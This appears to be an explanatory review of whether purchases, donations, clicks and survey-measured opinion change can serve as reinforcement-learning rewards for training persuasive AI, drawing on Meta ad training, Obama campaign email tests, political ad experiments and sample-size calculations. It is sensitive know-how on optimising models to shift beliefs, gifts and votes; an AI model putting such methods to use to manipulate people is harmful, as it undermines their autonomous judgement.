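# Purchases, donations and measured opinion change as training rewards for persuasive AI

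## How a model is trained to persuade, and what can be scored

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, and repeats this until the message is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it again for particular jobs, such as answering questions, writing code or persuading people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write advertisements that more Facebook users would click. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used records of earlier conversations to make several models better at shifting political opinions.

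One common form of this later training needs a score for each text the model produces. The score for a persuasive message can come from someone's judgement of how convincing it is, or from an outcome, meaning what people did or believed after reading it. Models improved quickly in mathematics and programming once developers could score their work automatically, by checking an answer or running a test. It is an open question whether purchases, donations and changed opinions could provide a comparable training signal for persuasion.

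### Reinforcement learning and the source of the score

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by repeatedly scoring its outputs. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a request for an email that asks for donations to a children's charity. The model produces several different emails, because its choice of each word is partly random. Something outside the model then gives each email a numerical score, called the reward. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its word probabilities, so that emails with an above-average reward become slightly more likely and the others slightly less. After many rounds over many prompts, the model mostly produces the sort of text that scored well.

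Training looks for the parameters that make the average reward r(x, y) as large as possible, where x is the prompt and y is the text. This procedure is the same for any task, and only the reward makes it training in persuasion. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since the model can otherwise start producing odd text that happens to score well. Jiang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for length, because their advertisements tended to grow too long.

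For ordinary chatbots the reward has mostly come from people's preferences. Paying someone to judge every text in the loop would be far too slow, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons (which of these two replies is better?) and train a second model to imitate them. This second model is the reward model. It takes in a text and puts out a score. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

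P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the comparisons people made. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a verification function (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). In mathematics, the function can return 1 if the model's answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise; for code, it can run a set of tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) says such rewards succeed because they are reliable and hard for the model to manipulate directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing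 that rules for the format and accuracy of answers were enough to train long step-by-step reasoning without human preference data, and calls the approach dominant for reasoning models.

Human preferences and verifiers pose different statistical problems as sources of reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the difficulty with human preferences is inferring what people value from judgements that are noisy and differ from person to person. A verifier gives a nearly exact signal, but correct answers may be rare, and a model that never produces one has nothing to learn from.

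An outcome reward is a training score computed from what a person did or believed after receiving a message. Jiang and colleagues place their click-based training somewhere between RLHF and verifiable rewards, which seems broadly fair. A click is a recorded fact that no panel has to agree on, but it may not show that the message persuaded anyone, since the person may have been bored, in a hurry, or about to buy the product anyway.

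### One charity appeal and its possible scores

Suppose a charity that pays for school meals asks a model to write an email appeal. The charity could start scoring the email before sending it, by asking each member of a panel to rate how persuasive it is from 0 to 100. A rating is a judgement, by a person or another model, of how good or persuasive a message is. Ratings arrive within minutes, and every panel member gives one without having to donate any money.

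After sending the email, the charity can record clicks on its link. Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times people received or saw the message. Calculating it requires a rule for counting repeat clicks. For example, M+R (2025), a consultancy that publishes yearly benchmarks for nonprofits, counts each subscriber only once in its measure of unique clicks, however often they click.

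A click may lead to a conversion, the action that the sender wants. For a shop, this is a purchase. The school-meals charity might count a mailing-list sign-up as one conversion and a donation as another. Here too, someone has to decide what counts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking with an AI model. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. They did not count participants who said they were willing to sign but then closed the page.

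Conversions are much rarer than clicks. *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* (2026), from the fundraising agency TrueSense, reports M+R's latest averages for fundraising emails as a 0.59% click-through rate and a 0.05% response rate, where a response is the main action that the email asks for. At those rates, 10,000 delivered appeals bring 59 clicks and five gifts. Advocacy emails have much higher rates, at 2.3% and 1.4%, or 230 clicks and 140 completed actions per 10,000 delivered. The rates also depend on the denominator. The response rate is measured per delivered message, whereas M+R measures a donation page's conversion rate per page view, which leaves out everyone who never clicked.

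Jiang and colleagues trained on click-through rate, which they describe as a proxy for conversion rate, because conversions are sparse and their rate is therefore far noisier. Clicks can miss some conversions, however. Nonprofits separately track what they call view-through revenue, which consists of gifts from people who saw an advertisement, did not click, and donated later, typically within 30 days. If a charity trained its model on clicks, the advertisement would receive no reward for those gifts.

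If the charity also cares about what people believe, it can ask readers before and after the email how far they agree, from 0 to 100, with a statement such as "free school meals do a great deal of good". Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions this way in their 2025 experiments, with three such questions on each issue. The charity can also ask the same people again some months later to find out whether the change has lasted. These answers are outcomes too, although they show only what people report on a form.

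### From answers to a persuasion effect

People's answers can change for reasons other than the email, so the difference between their first and second answers does not by itself measure persuasion. A report on child hunger may be in the news that week, or being asked the first time may set someone thinking. To isolate the email's effect, the charity needs a control group, picked at random from the same pool, that does not get the appeal. This group might instead read something of the same length on an unrelated subject. The persuasion effect is the difference in the outcome between the people who received the persuasive message and the control group.

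Suppose the average answers come out as follows.

| Average agreement, 0–100 | Before | Straight after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the appeal | 50 | 62 | 57 |
| Control group | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Scores rose from 50 to 62 among people who read the appeal and from 50 to 54 in the control group. The persuasion effect is the difference between the final scores, 62 − 54 = 8 percentage points (one percentage point is one point on the scale). Six months later, the difference is 57 − 55 = 2 points, so the effect's durability, the share of it that has lasted, is a quarter. With real data, the two groups rarely start with exactly the same score, so researchers adjust for the earlier answers, which also makes the estimate more precise.

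The same subtraction works for actions. If the outcome is yes or no, the effect is the difference between the shares of the two groups who act, so one percentage point means one more person in every hundred. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked with a persuasive model were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. For donations, the effect is the difference in average gifts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

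Marketers more often run an A/B test, which assigns people at random to different versions of a message and compares the results. If readers of version A end at 62 and readers of version B at 59, A is better by three points. The charity doesn't need a control group to learn this, but without one it can't tell whether either version beats sending nothing. That may not matter much for training, since reinforcement learning mostly depends on which texts did better than others. Political campaigns also test their messages experimentally, and *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a large archive of experiments that campaigns had run for themselves.

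These experiments measure persuasion as an average effect across a group, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each text. No reader can both receive the appeal and not receive it, so when one woman moves from 50 to 70, nobody can tell how many of those 20 points came from the email. The charity could send each email to many people and use the average, but this is slow and uses up readers. It could use each person's raw change as a rough estimate of the effect. Or it could train a reward model on outcomes instead of preferences, and use it to estimate how well an email would do before anyone reads it. Jiang and colleagues built a reward model of this sort from clicks, and Hackenburg and colleagues built one from changes in political opinion.

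### Why a rating is not an outcome

A rating and a survey answer can both be a number from 0 to 100 that a reader types into a box, but they measure different things. A reader who is asked "How persuasive is this email?" reports how persuasive it seems, perhaps to himself, perhaps to some other reader he has in mind. The answer to "How much good do free school meals do?" is an outcome, because it records what the reader thinks of school meals after reading the email, and the charity infers the email's effect by comparing groups.

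How persuasive a message seems can differ from how much it changes opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experimental literature, notes that readers may find a message very persuasive in principle and still keep their own view. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another review, describes the link between arguments' perceived and actual effectiveness as relatively weak. Professional experience doesn't seem to help much in predicting which messages will work. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than laypeople did.

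Ratings still carry some information. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. But this correlation is across people, and a training loop has to choose between messages. For example, readers of appeal A might rate it 70 on average and end at 60 on the agreement scale, while readers of appeal B rate it 65 and end at 66. If the readers in each group who rated their appeal higher also agree more, ratings and agreement can correlate quite strongly across all the readers, but a charity that picks the appeal with the higher average rating still picks the worse one.

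In the Save the Children experiment, the two kinds of score agreed. Participants rated the AI model above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, and the model also raised more money. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, the ratings were partly a result of successful persuasion, and a panel that reads an appeal without being asked for money could not provide them.

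A model trained on ratings learns to write what raters find persuasive, and its ratings will keep improving even if no one donates more. Training on outcomes avoids this problem, but it requires waiting for real people to act and separating the message's effect from everything else that influences them. It is worthwhile only if the resulting model moves people more than one trained on ratings, or than a good general model with a well-written prompt, and does so with a feasible number of readers.

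## The case that outcomes can serve as a ground-truth reward

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Inventing a diet takes a minute, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years. Wei argues that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He calls this the verifier's law and expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The case for training on outcomes is that persuasion is, or could become, easy to verify.

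Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- objective: everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scalable: a developer can check many solutions at the same time;
- low noise: the check tracks the real quality of a solution as closely as possible;
- continuous: the scores can rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei reasons that quick checks allow more training steps and that exact checks make each step more informative. As evidence, he notes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has since solved most of those benchmarks. This is suggestive, but Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

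Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter version, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires a training environment that is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy describes training on verifiable rewards as the major new stage of that year.

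A shop can judge an advertisement by whether it sells, no matter how clumsy it is or how much raters love it. This works even though people disagree about what makes a good argument. A sale is what the shop wants, so for the shop it is a ground truth in a sense that a rating cannot be.

A larger sample also reduces errors in outcomes more reliably than errors in ratings. Whether one reader donates depends partly on her mood and bank balance, but these influences tend to average out across many readers if the charity picks them at random. Quadrupling the number of readers halves the random error. If raters share a weakness for eloquent appeals, however, hiring more of them makes the average rating more precise but leaves that bias in place. A sender with a large enough audience can therefore make an outcome score about as precise as it is willing to pay for, provided it measures the outcome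 it wants.

### Outcomes against Wei's criteria

The table applies Wei's criteria to five possible rewards for a persuasive message and, for comparison, to a mathematics answer. The entries are judgements, and some would change with the size of the sender's audience.

| Reward | Objective | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answer | Yes | Seconds | Yes | Yes | By averaging |
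| Rating | Partly | Seconds to minutes | Yes, with models as raters | Partly | Yes |
| Click | Yes | Minutes to hours | Yes, on a large platform | Partly | By averaging |
| Purchase | Yes | Hours to weeks | Large sellers only | No | By averaging, or in money |
| Donation | Yes | Hours to weeks | Large mailing lists only | No | By averaging, or in money |
| Opinion change in a survey | Partly | Minutes | Yes, at a price per person | No | Yes |

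Once the sender has fixed its counting rules, nobody disputes whether a person clicked, bought or gave. Survey answers are only partly objective. Everyone can agree that a man's answer moved from 50 to 70 but still disagree about whether his belief changed, because he may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Every row except the first is also limited because, unlike the solution to an equation, the best answer can vary between audiences and over time. The best appeal for one mailing list may be a poor one for another list, or for the same list next year.

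None of the human outcomes can be checked within a few seconds, which is Wei's standard. A big mailing can produce usable donation figures within an hour, but some buyers take weeks to make a purchase, and anyone who wants to reward lasting opinion change has to wait months. Wei notes that once someone has written an answer key or a set of tests, checking each new solution takes almost no time. The nearest equivalent for persuasion is a reward model trained on past outcomes, which can score a new message immediately, but its score is a prediction and may be wrong.

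The number of outcomes a sender can collect depends mostly on how many people it can reach. Fundraising emails bring in about five gifts per 10,000 delivered on average, so a charity with 100,000 subscribers can expect about 50 gifts from a mailing, split among all the versions it wants to compare. A platform that shows ads to millions of people can test many texts at once and still collect plenty of clicks for each.

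Wei uses "noise" to mean anything that separates the score from the quality of the solution. That includes the gap between clicking and buying, and everything besides the message that sways a survey answer. Purchases and donations are also noisy because they are rare, so the count for a small group of readers depends mostly on luck. Ratings vary less than any of these outcomes, but they can consistently favor the wrong message.

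The last column poses the fewest problems. One reader either clicks or doesn't, but the share of readers who click can take almost any value between 0 and 1. Wei similarly notes that AI benchmarks that mark each solution right or wrong give a continuous score when the results are averaged over many examples. Across all the columns, clicks come closest to a verifiable reward, partly because they measure something that matters less than a purchase or a donation.

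### People do not reset

Karpathy's first condition is the one persuasion plainly fails. A model can attempt the same equation a thousand times without changing it, but someone who has read a charity's appeal now knows its arguments, may already have given, and may resent a second request. In a long conversation, the developer also can't go back to the fifth message and try another reply on the same person.

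The usual substitute for retesting the same person is to test a new one, drawn at random from the same pool. This keeps the starting point the same on average, but it uses up at least one person per attempt, and differences between people affect the score. Suppose a training program compares eight versions of an appeal and sends each to one reader. The version sent to the most generous reader will probably win, even if it is bad. Eight answers to an equation can be compared fairly because they are all checked against the same equation. Sending each version of the appeal to thousands of randomly chosen readers also makes the comparison fair, because large random groups resemble one another. Marketers and campaigns have done roughly this for years.

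### Fundraising emails

Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign chose its fundraising emails by experiment. Showalter (2013), in *What Drives Action Online?*, describes the routine she oversaw as the campaign's director of digital analytics. For each national mailing, staff wrote four messages, sometimes six, and gave each three subject lines. They sent these 12 or 18 versions to about 20% of the list, waited an hour, and sent the winner to everyone else. The messages usually had one subject line in common, so that analysts could compare the messages themselves.

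In one test of 18 versions, the best brought in $34,308 from 514 donors and the worst $13,795 from 246. The full mailing raised $3.7 million. Showalter calculated that the worst version would have raised $2.2 million less, and an average one $1.5 million less. These projected gains are probably a little high, since the top version of 18 has usually had some luck. But luck can't explain most of the spread. With an average of 322 donors per version, the standard deviation would be about 18 if the groups were equal in size and the versions equally good. It was actually about 77.

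The same test shows that it matters which outcome is rewarded. The version with the subject line "You decide" had the fewest donors, 222, but raised the third-largest sum, $27,185, presumably because a few people gave a lot. Training would have pushed a model away from that email if the reward were the number of donors, and toward it if the reward were dollars raised.

Results from a small group can also forecast the full result well. *Crunching data in the campaign cave* (Leddy, 2013) describes a model built by Michelangelo D'Agostino, one of the campaign's analysts, that projected $2.5 million for an email with the subject line "I will be outspent" and $545,000 for the same appeal under "Thankful every day". The campaign sent the first and raised $2.6 million. This is one email, and a famous success, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts usually were.

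Staff could not reliably pick the winners by judgement. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), writers, analysts and managers regularly bet on which versions would do best, and Showalter said they were "so bad at predicting" that it reinforced the need for testing. To her surprise, plain-text links, giant fonts and ugly yellow highlighting beat more attractive designs. This is encouraging for the use of outcomes as rewards, because counting donations revealed methods that the experts would have rejected.

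However, some of the methods became less effective over time. Showalter's team suspected that the yellow highlighting worked only because it was new, so they divided recipients into eight groups and tested every sequence of highlighted and plain emails across three consecutive emails. They found that novelty did matter. Swear words in subject lines also lost their effect. Benton's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing* records the email director's rule to "test and re-test", and the campaign ran 84 A/B tests on a single day in October. A model trained on donations from the spring would have learned some methods that no longer worked by the autumn.

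Showalter estimates that testing brought in about $200 million of the more than $500 million that the campaign raised online, and calls this figure conservative. She is judging her own team's work, and checking the estimate would require a comparable list of people who received only untested emails for the whole campaign. A large gain is still quite plausible, given how much results differed between versions.

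### The campaigns' own advertising experiments

Political advertisements usually aim to win votes, which are secret, so campaigns test the advertisements with surveys. The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed comes from Swayable, a company that runs such tests. It covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, with 617 video advertisements from 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign's video or an unrelated one, for example about texting while driving, and then answered questions such as how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

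The average advertisement moved voting intention by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, by 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. A model can't learn from a reward if every message does equally well, so the advertisements' effects must also differ from one another. After using a statistical model to remove differences due to chance, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the same three groups of races. The first figure is as corrected in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. On average the standard deviation was about half the mean effect, so advertisements are commonly 50% better or worse than average.

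The researchers then asked whether anyone could have picked out the better advertisements from their content. Research assistants coded each one for features such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a feature having the same significant effect in every type of election where the researchers tested it: "pushier" advertisements made people like the candidate more, but didn't consistently affect voting intention. The main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on voting intention, depending on the election. A developer therefore can't replace the outcome with a checklist of persuasive features. But lessons from one election may not carry over to the next, the same problem the Obama team had with its highlighting.

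The ranking seems fairly stable over a shorter period. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again.

One study simulated a typical US Senate campaign to estimate the value of testing advertisements. It assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that each survey respondent costs $2.50. For many combinations of the number of advertisements and the number of respondents, it simulated 10,000 experiments, selected the apparent winner each time, and spent the rest of the budget on showing it. The best strategy spent about 10–13% of the media budget on testing.

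Testing advertisements gained the simulated campaign 1,581 votes on a $1 million budget and 15,197 votes on a $5 million budget. At $200 per vote, those budgets would otherwise buy 5,000 and 25,000 votes, so the gains are about 32% and 61%. The richer campaign benefits more because it can afford larger tests and shows the better advertisement to more people.

These results come from a simulation. According to the errata, an advertisement's effect on real voters is about a hundredth of its effect in the survey. The simulation assumes that all effects shrink in the same proportion, so the advertisement that persuades best in the survey also persuades best on television. Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of this assumption, but they cite research in which the messages that persuaded best in surveys also tended to be the most effective at changing behavior.

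Campaigns evidently find the tests worth buying. Swayable tested advertisements in 20 of the 36 closest US House races before the 2022 election, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. The company claims in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

### From choosing drafts to training the writer

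In all of this testing, people wrote the messages, and the outcomes were used only to choose among them. There is reasonably good evidence that this selection works, at least for senders with large audiences. Reinforcement learning would use the same outcomes to train the model that writes the messages. The claim that this would achieve much more still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

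There is some case for training on outcomes instead of only using them to pick the best advertisement, because selection has diminishing returns. If the true effects of advertisements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation half the size of the mean, the best of 10 will be about 1.8 times as effective as the average and the best of 100 about 2.3 times, even if the test identifies the winner perfectly, so making ten times as many adds fairly little. Training would improve the average draft, so each round of testing would start from better material. However, the email tests and the Swayable archive don't show how many rounds of improvement are possible before the gains run out. Wei's examples don't help much either, since they come from puzzles, code and mathematics, where the check is nearly exact.

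Meta tried using an outcome, clicks, as the reward for training a model that writes advertisements. Jiang and colleagues place their method between preference training and verifiable rewards because thousands of Facebook users in effect "rate" each advertisement by clicking or not clicking. In a large field experiment, the trained model's advertisements had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those of a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The researchers expect the method to work wherever there is a concrete measure of performance, such as in online shopping, customer support and educational technology, but they demonstrated it only for clicks on advertisements.

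Verifiability also isn't enough, because someone has to decide to do the training. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever AI developers put into the training mix. Dubach adds that a company can build a verifiable environment in its own field and train a model there, even if the leading laboratories have no interest in it. For persuasion, the companies best placed to do this already show messages to millions of people and record what those people do next.

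## The case that outcomes are too rare and too noisy

Even a company that shows messages to millions of people can have too few outcomes to train on. Most people ignore a given message, a good message usually does only slightly better than a fairly good one, and people buy, donate and vote for many reasons unrelated to the message. Sceptics make their best case against outcome rewards by quantifying these points.

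### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a shop shows each of two advertisements to n people, and a share p of each group buys something. Each person's outcome is 1 if they buy and 0 if they don't, with a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n people divides the variance by n, and subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles it. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is therefore √(2p(1 − p)/n).

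The shop wants to avoid declaring a winner that was merely lucky. At the usual standard, 5% significance, two equally good advertisements produce a false winner 5% of the time, and the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. The shop also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference, d. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test detects the difference four times out of five. For this, d must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so

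d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people for each advertisement:

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16 · p(1 − p)/d²

For answers on a scale, the variance of the answers replaces p(1 − p). Because the difference d is squared, a difference half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

Two advertisements with click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% differ, in relative terms, by about as much as the 6.7% gain that Jiang and colleagues measured for Meta's trained model. With p at the midpoint, 3.2%, the formula gives 16 × 0.032 × 0.968/0.002², or about 124,000 impressions (showings) for each advertisement, which Facebook can easily supply.

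Purchases require larger samples. If 1.5% of people buy after seeing one advertisement and 1.575% buy after seeing another, a relative improvement of 5%, the shop must show each advertisement to about 430,000 people to detect the difference. For rare outcomes like this, detecting a relative improvement of r takes about 16/r² conversions per advertisement, regardless of the exact conversion rate. A 5% improvement therefore takes about 6,400 purchases per advertisement. The rarer purchases are, the more people the shop must reach to get that many, which helps explain why Meta trained on clicks.

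Suppose people's opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting an 8-point effect, like that of the school-meals appeal in the earlier example, takes only about 160 people in each group. But the charity also wants to know which of two good appeals is better, and if their effects differ by one point, it needs 10,000 readers for each. If people's answers before and after the appeal have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variance and reduces the number of readers needed for each appeal to 3,600.

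Voting intention is a yes-or-no outcome, and Hewitt and colleagues put its standard deviation at 50 points in an evenly divided electorate. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was 1.4 points in 2018 (corrected from 1.5 in the article's errata) and only 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race. The table uses these two figures as the differences to detect.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per version |
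|---|---|---|
| Click | 3.1% or 3.3% | 124,000 |
| Purchase | 1.5% or 1.575% | 430,000 |
| Gift from a fundraising email | 0.05% or 0.0525% | 13 million |
| Agreement, 0–100 (assumed standard deviation 25) | 1 point | 10,000 |
| Voting intention, 2018 | 1.4 points (corrected estimate) | 20,000 |
| Voting intention, 2020 presidential race | 0.3 points | 440,000 |

The last row means that a single comparison between two presidential advertisements would take about 890,000 respondents, more than took part in all 146 experiments in the Swayable archive combined. Knowing each respondent's party and past vote would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but a training run needs thousands of comparisons.

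The Obama campaign needed far fewer people because its emails differed so much. The best of the 18 versions in Showalter's test had 60% more donors than the average one, a difference that can be detected with only a few dozen donors per version. The sceptics' argument therefore gets stronger as a sender's drafts become more alike. Training tends to make them more alike, because the model learns to stop writing the bad ones.

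### Small effects in the field

The effects of real advertising are often tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what people buy. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyzes 25 randomized experiments with large US retailers and financial firms. Conditions for measurement were good because the researchers could link individuals to their purchases and the median campaign reached more than a million people.

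In a typical campaign, the retailer spent 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales over the period were $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, since most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. By the formula, detecting the 35 cents takes 16 × (75/0.35)², or about 735,000 people in each group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would fail to detect this profitable campaign's effect 74% of the time.

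That is only a comparison between advertising and no advertising. If a second advertisement were 50% more effective than the first, it would raise sales by another 17.5 cents per person, and the retailer would need 2.9 million people per advertisement to detect the improvement.

Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people, and the median experiment for financial firms 1,241 times as many. The outcome for the financial firms was opening an account, which only about one person in a thousand did. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide.

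Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. This exception matters for training, because sales of a product that almost nobody buys without seeing the advertisement have much less background noise. Lewis and Rao also found that campaigns that spent more per person were easier to measure, because such campaigns need a larger effect to earn the same return.

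The effect on votes may be too small to detect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new ones in which canvassers spoke to voters at their doors. Its best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in a general election was zero. The pooled estimate for contact in the last two months before the election was 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate this as a best guess of one voter persuaded in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. An experiment would need about 2.6 million voters in each group to detect an effect of one in 800.

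The same kinds of contact worked better when voters could not simply follow their party. Across experiments on ballot measures, the average effect was 3.2 points, which is large enough to detect with a few thousand people per group. For primary elections the average was 4.5 points, though its confidence interval includes zero. Contact early in a general election campaign also had some effect, but it faded before election day. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is an average over what campaigns had tried by 2016, and they add that campaigns might still develop more persuasive messages.

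In presidential races, there is also little evidence that some messages persuade much better than others. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In most weeks, they randomly assigned 1,000 people to watch one of two campaign advertisements, both, or an advertisement for car insurance. The average campaign advertisement moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, and voting intention by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied between advertisements by no more than chance would produce.

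This doesn't prove that the advertisements were equally good. With about 250 people in each weekly group, the standard error for voting intention is around 4.5 points before any adjustment, several times larger than the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues later found real differences between advertisements using a much bigger archive, and they say nobody could have estimated those differences with reasonable precision without it. The two studies are fairly consistent. Advertisements differ, but in presidential races the differences are too small to detect with 34,000 people.

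Coppock and colleagues also point out that if journals had published only their significant results, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and theorists might have invented reasons for them. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest positive effect as 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average. A model trained on those weekly results would have made a similar mistake, copying the content of an advertisement that scored well by chance.

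Results from actual votes are similar to those from survey answers. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized which precincts received online advertisements and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share, although the advertisements accumulated more than 1.1 million impressions.

Most of this evidence concerns short advertisements and brief visits in elections where people already had firm views. Conversations with AI models have had much larger effects on some outcomes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the smaller of the two effects was 12.8 points, which 250 people in each group would be enough to detect. Detecting a difference between two persuasive conversations would take more people, but a developer training a model for conversations about unfamiliar issues would still find effects far easier to detect than one trying to swing a presidential election.

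### The argument from evolution

A contributor to an online forum about AI argued that AI will be superhuman at mathematics long before it is superhuman at persuasion. On this view, persuading others has long affected people's chances of reproducing, so evolution has optimized the human mind heavily for persuasion and hardly at all for mathematics. That leaves a machine less room to beat people at persuasion. Computers can also check answers in mathematics and programming, while feedback on persuasion takes a long time to arrive.

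The contributor was not very sure of this. Language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to improve them. Another participant replied that people on r/changemyview expect careful analogies and well-researched arguments, which may have little to do with persuasion elsewhere. The contributor agreed, and contrasted such writing with whatever skills Charles Manson used to build a cult.

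The evolutionary argument is some evidence that people are good at persuasion, but it is little evidence about how quickly a model can learn it. The skills that evolution favored also may not be the ones that matter in a text conversation, where nobody can use a kind face or an old friendship. In the Save the Children experiment, the AI model raised about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Evolution is itself an example of learning from rare, late and very noisy outcomes. It succeeded by using an enormous number of lives, which suggests that the main difficulty with noisy outcomes is how many of them are needed.

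### Learning without significant results

A shop choosing a single advertisement needs to be fairly sure it has chosen correctly. Reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments and can make progress even if a large minority of them are wrong, so it doesn't need a statistically significant result for each comparison.

In the basic form of the method, the training program multiplies each text's score by the direction in which the parameters must move to make that text more likely, written ∇log π(y|x). Suppose that the program receives r + ε instead of the true score r, where ε is random error that averages zero for every text. Then

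E[(r + ε) · ∇log π(y|x)] = E[r · ∇log π(y|x)]

where E stands for the average over many samples. The errors cancel, so the average update is exactly what it would be with a perfect score.

Noise still makes individual updates more erratic. Averaging over more outcomes reduces the error, and the number needed for a given reliability is proportional to σ²/d², the variance of the noise divided by the square of the effect. The sample-size formula multiplies this same ratio by 16. Without the requirement of statistical significance, the multiplier can be smaller, but the required number still scales with σ²/d².

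The saving can still be large. The next table shows how often, in smaller tests, the advertisement with a true purchase rate of 1.575% would have a higher measured rate than the one with a true rate of 1.5%.

| People per advertisement | Chance that the better one wins |
|---|---|
| 430,000 | Over 99% |
| 54,000 | 84% |
| 15,000 | 70% |
| 3,500 | 60% |

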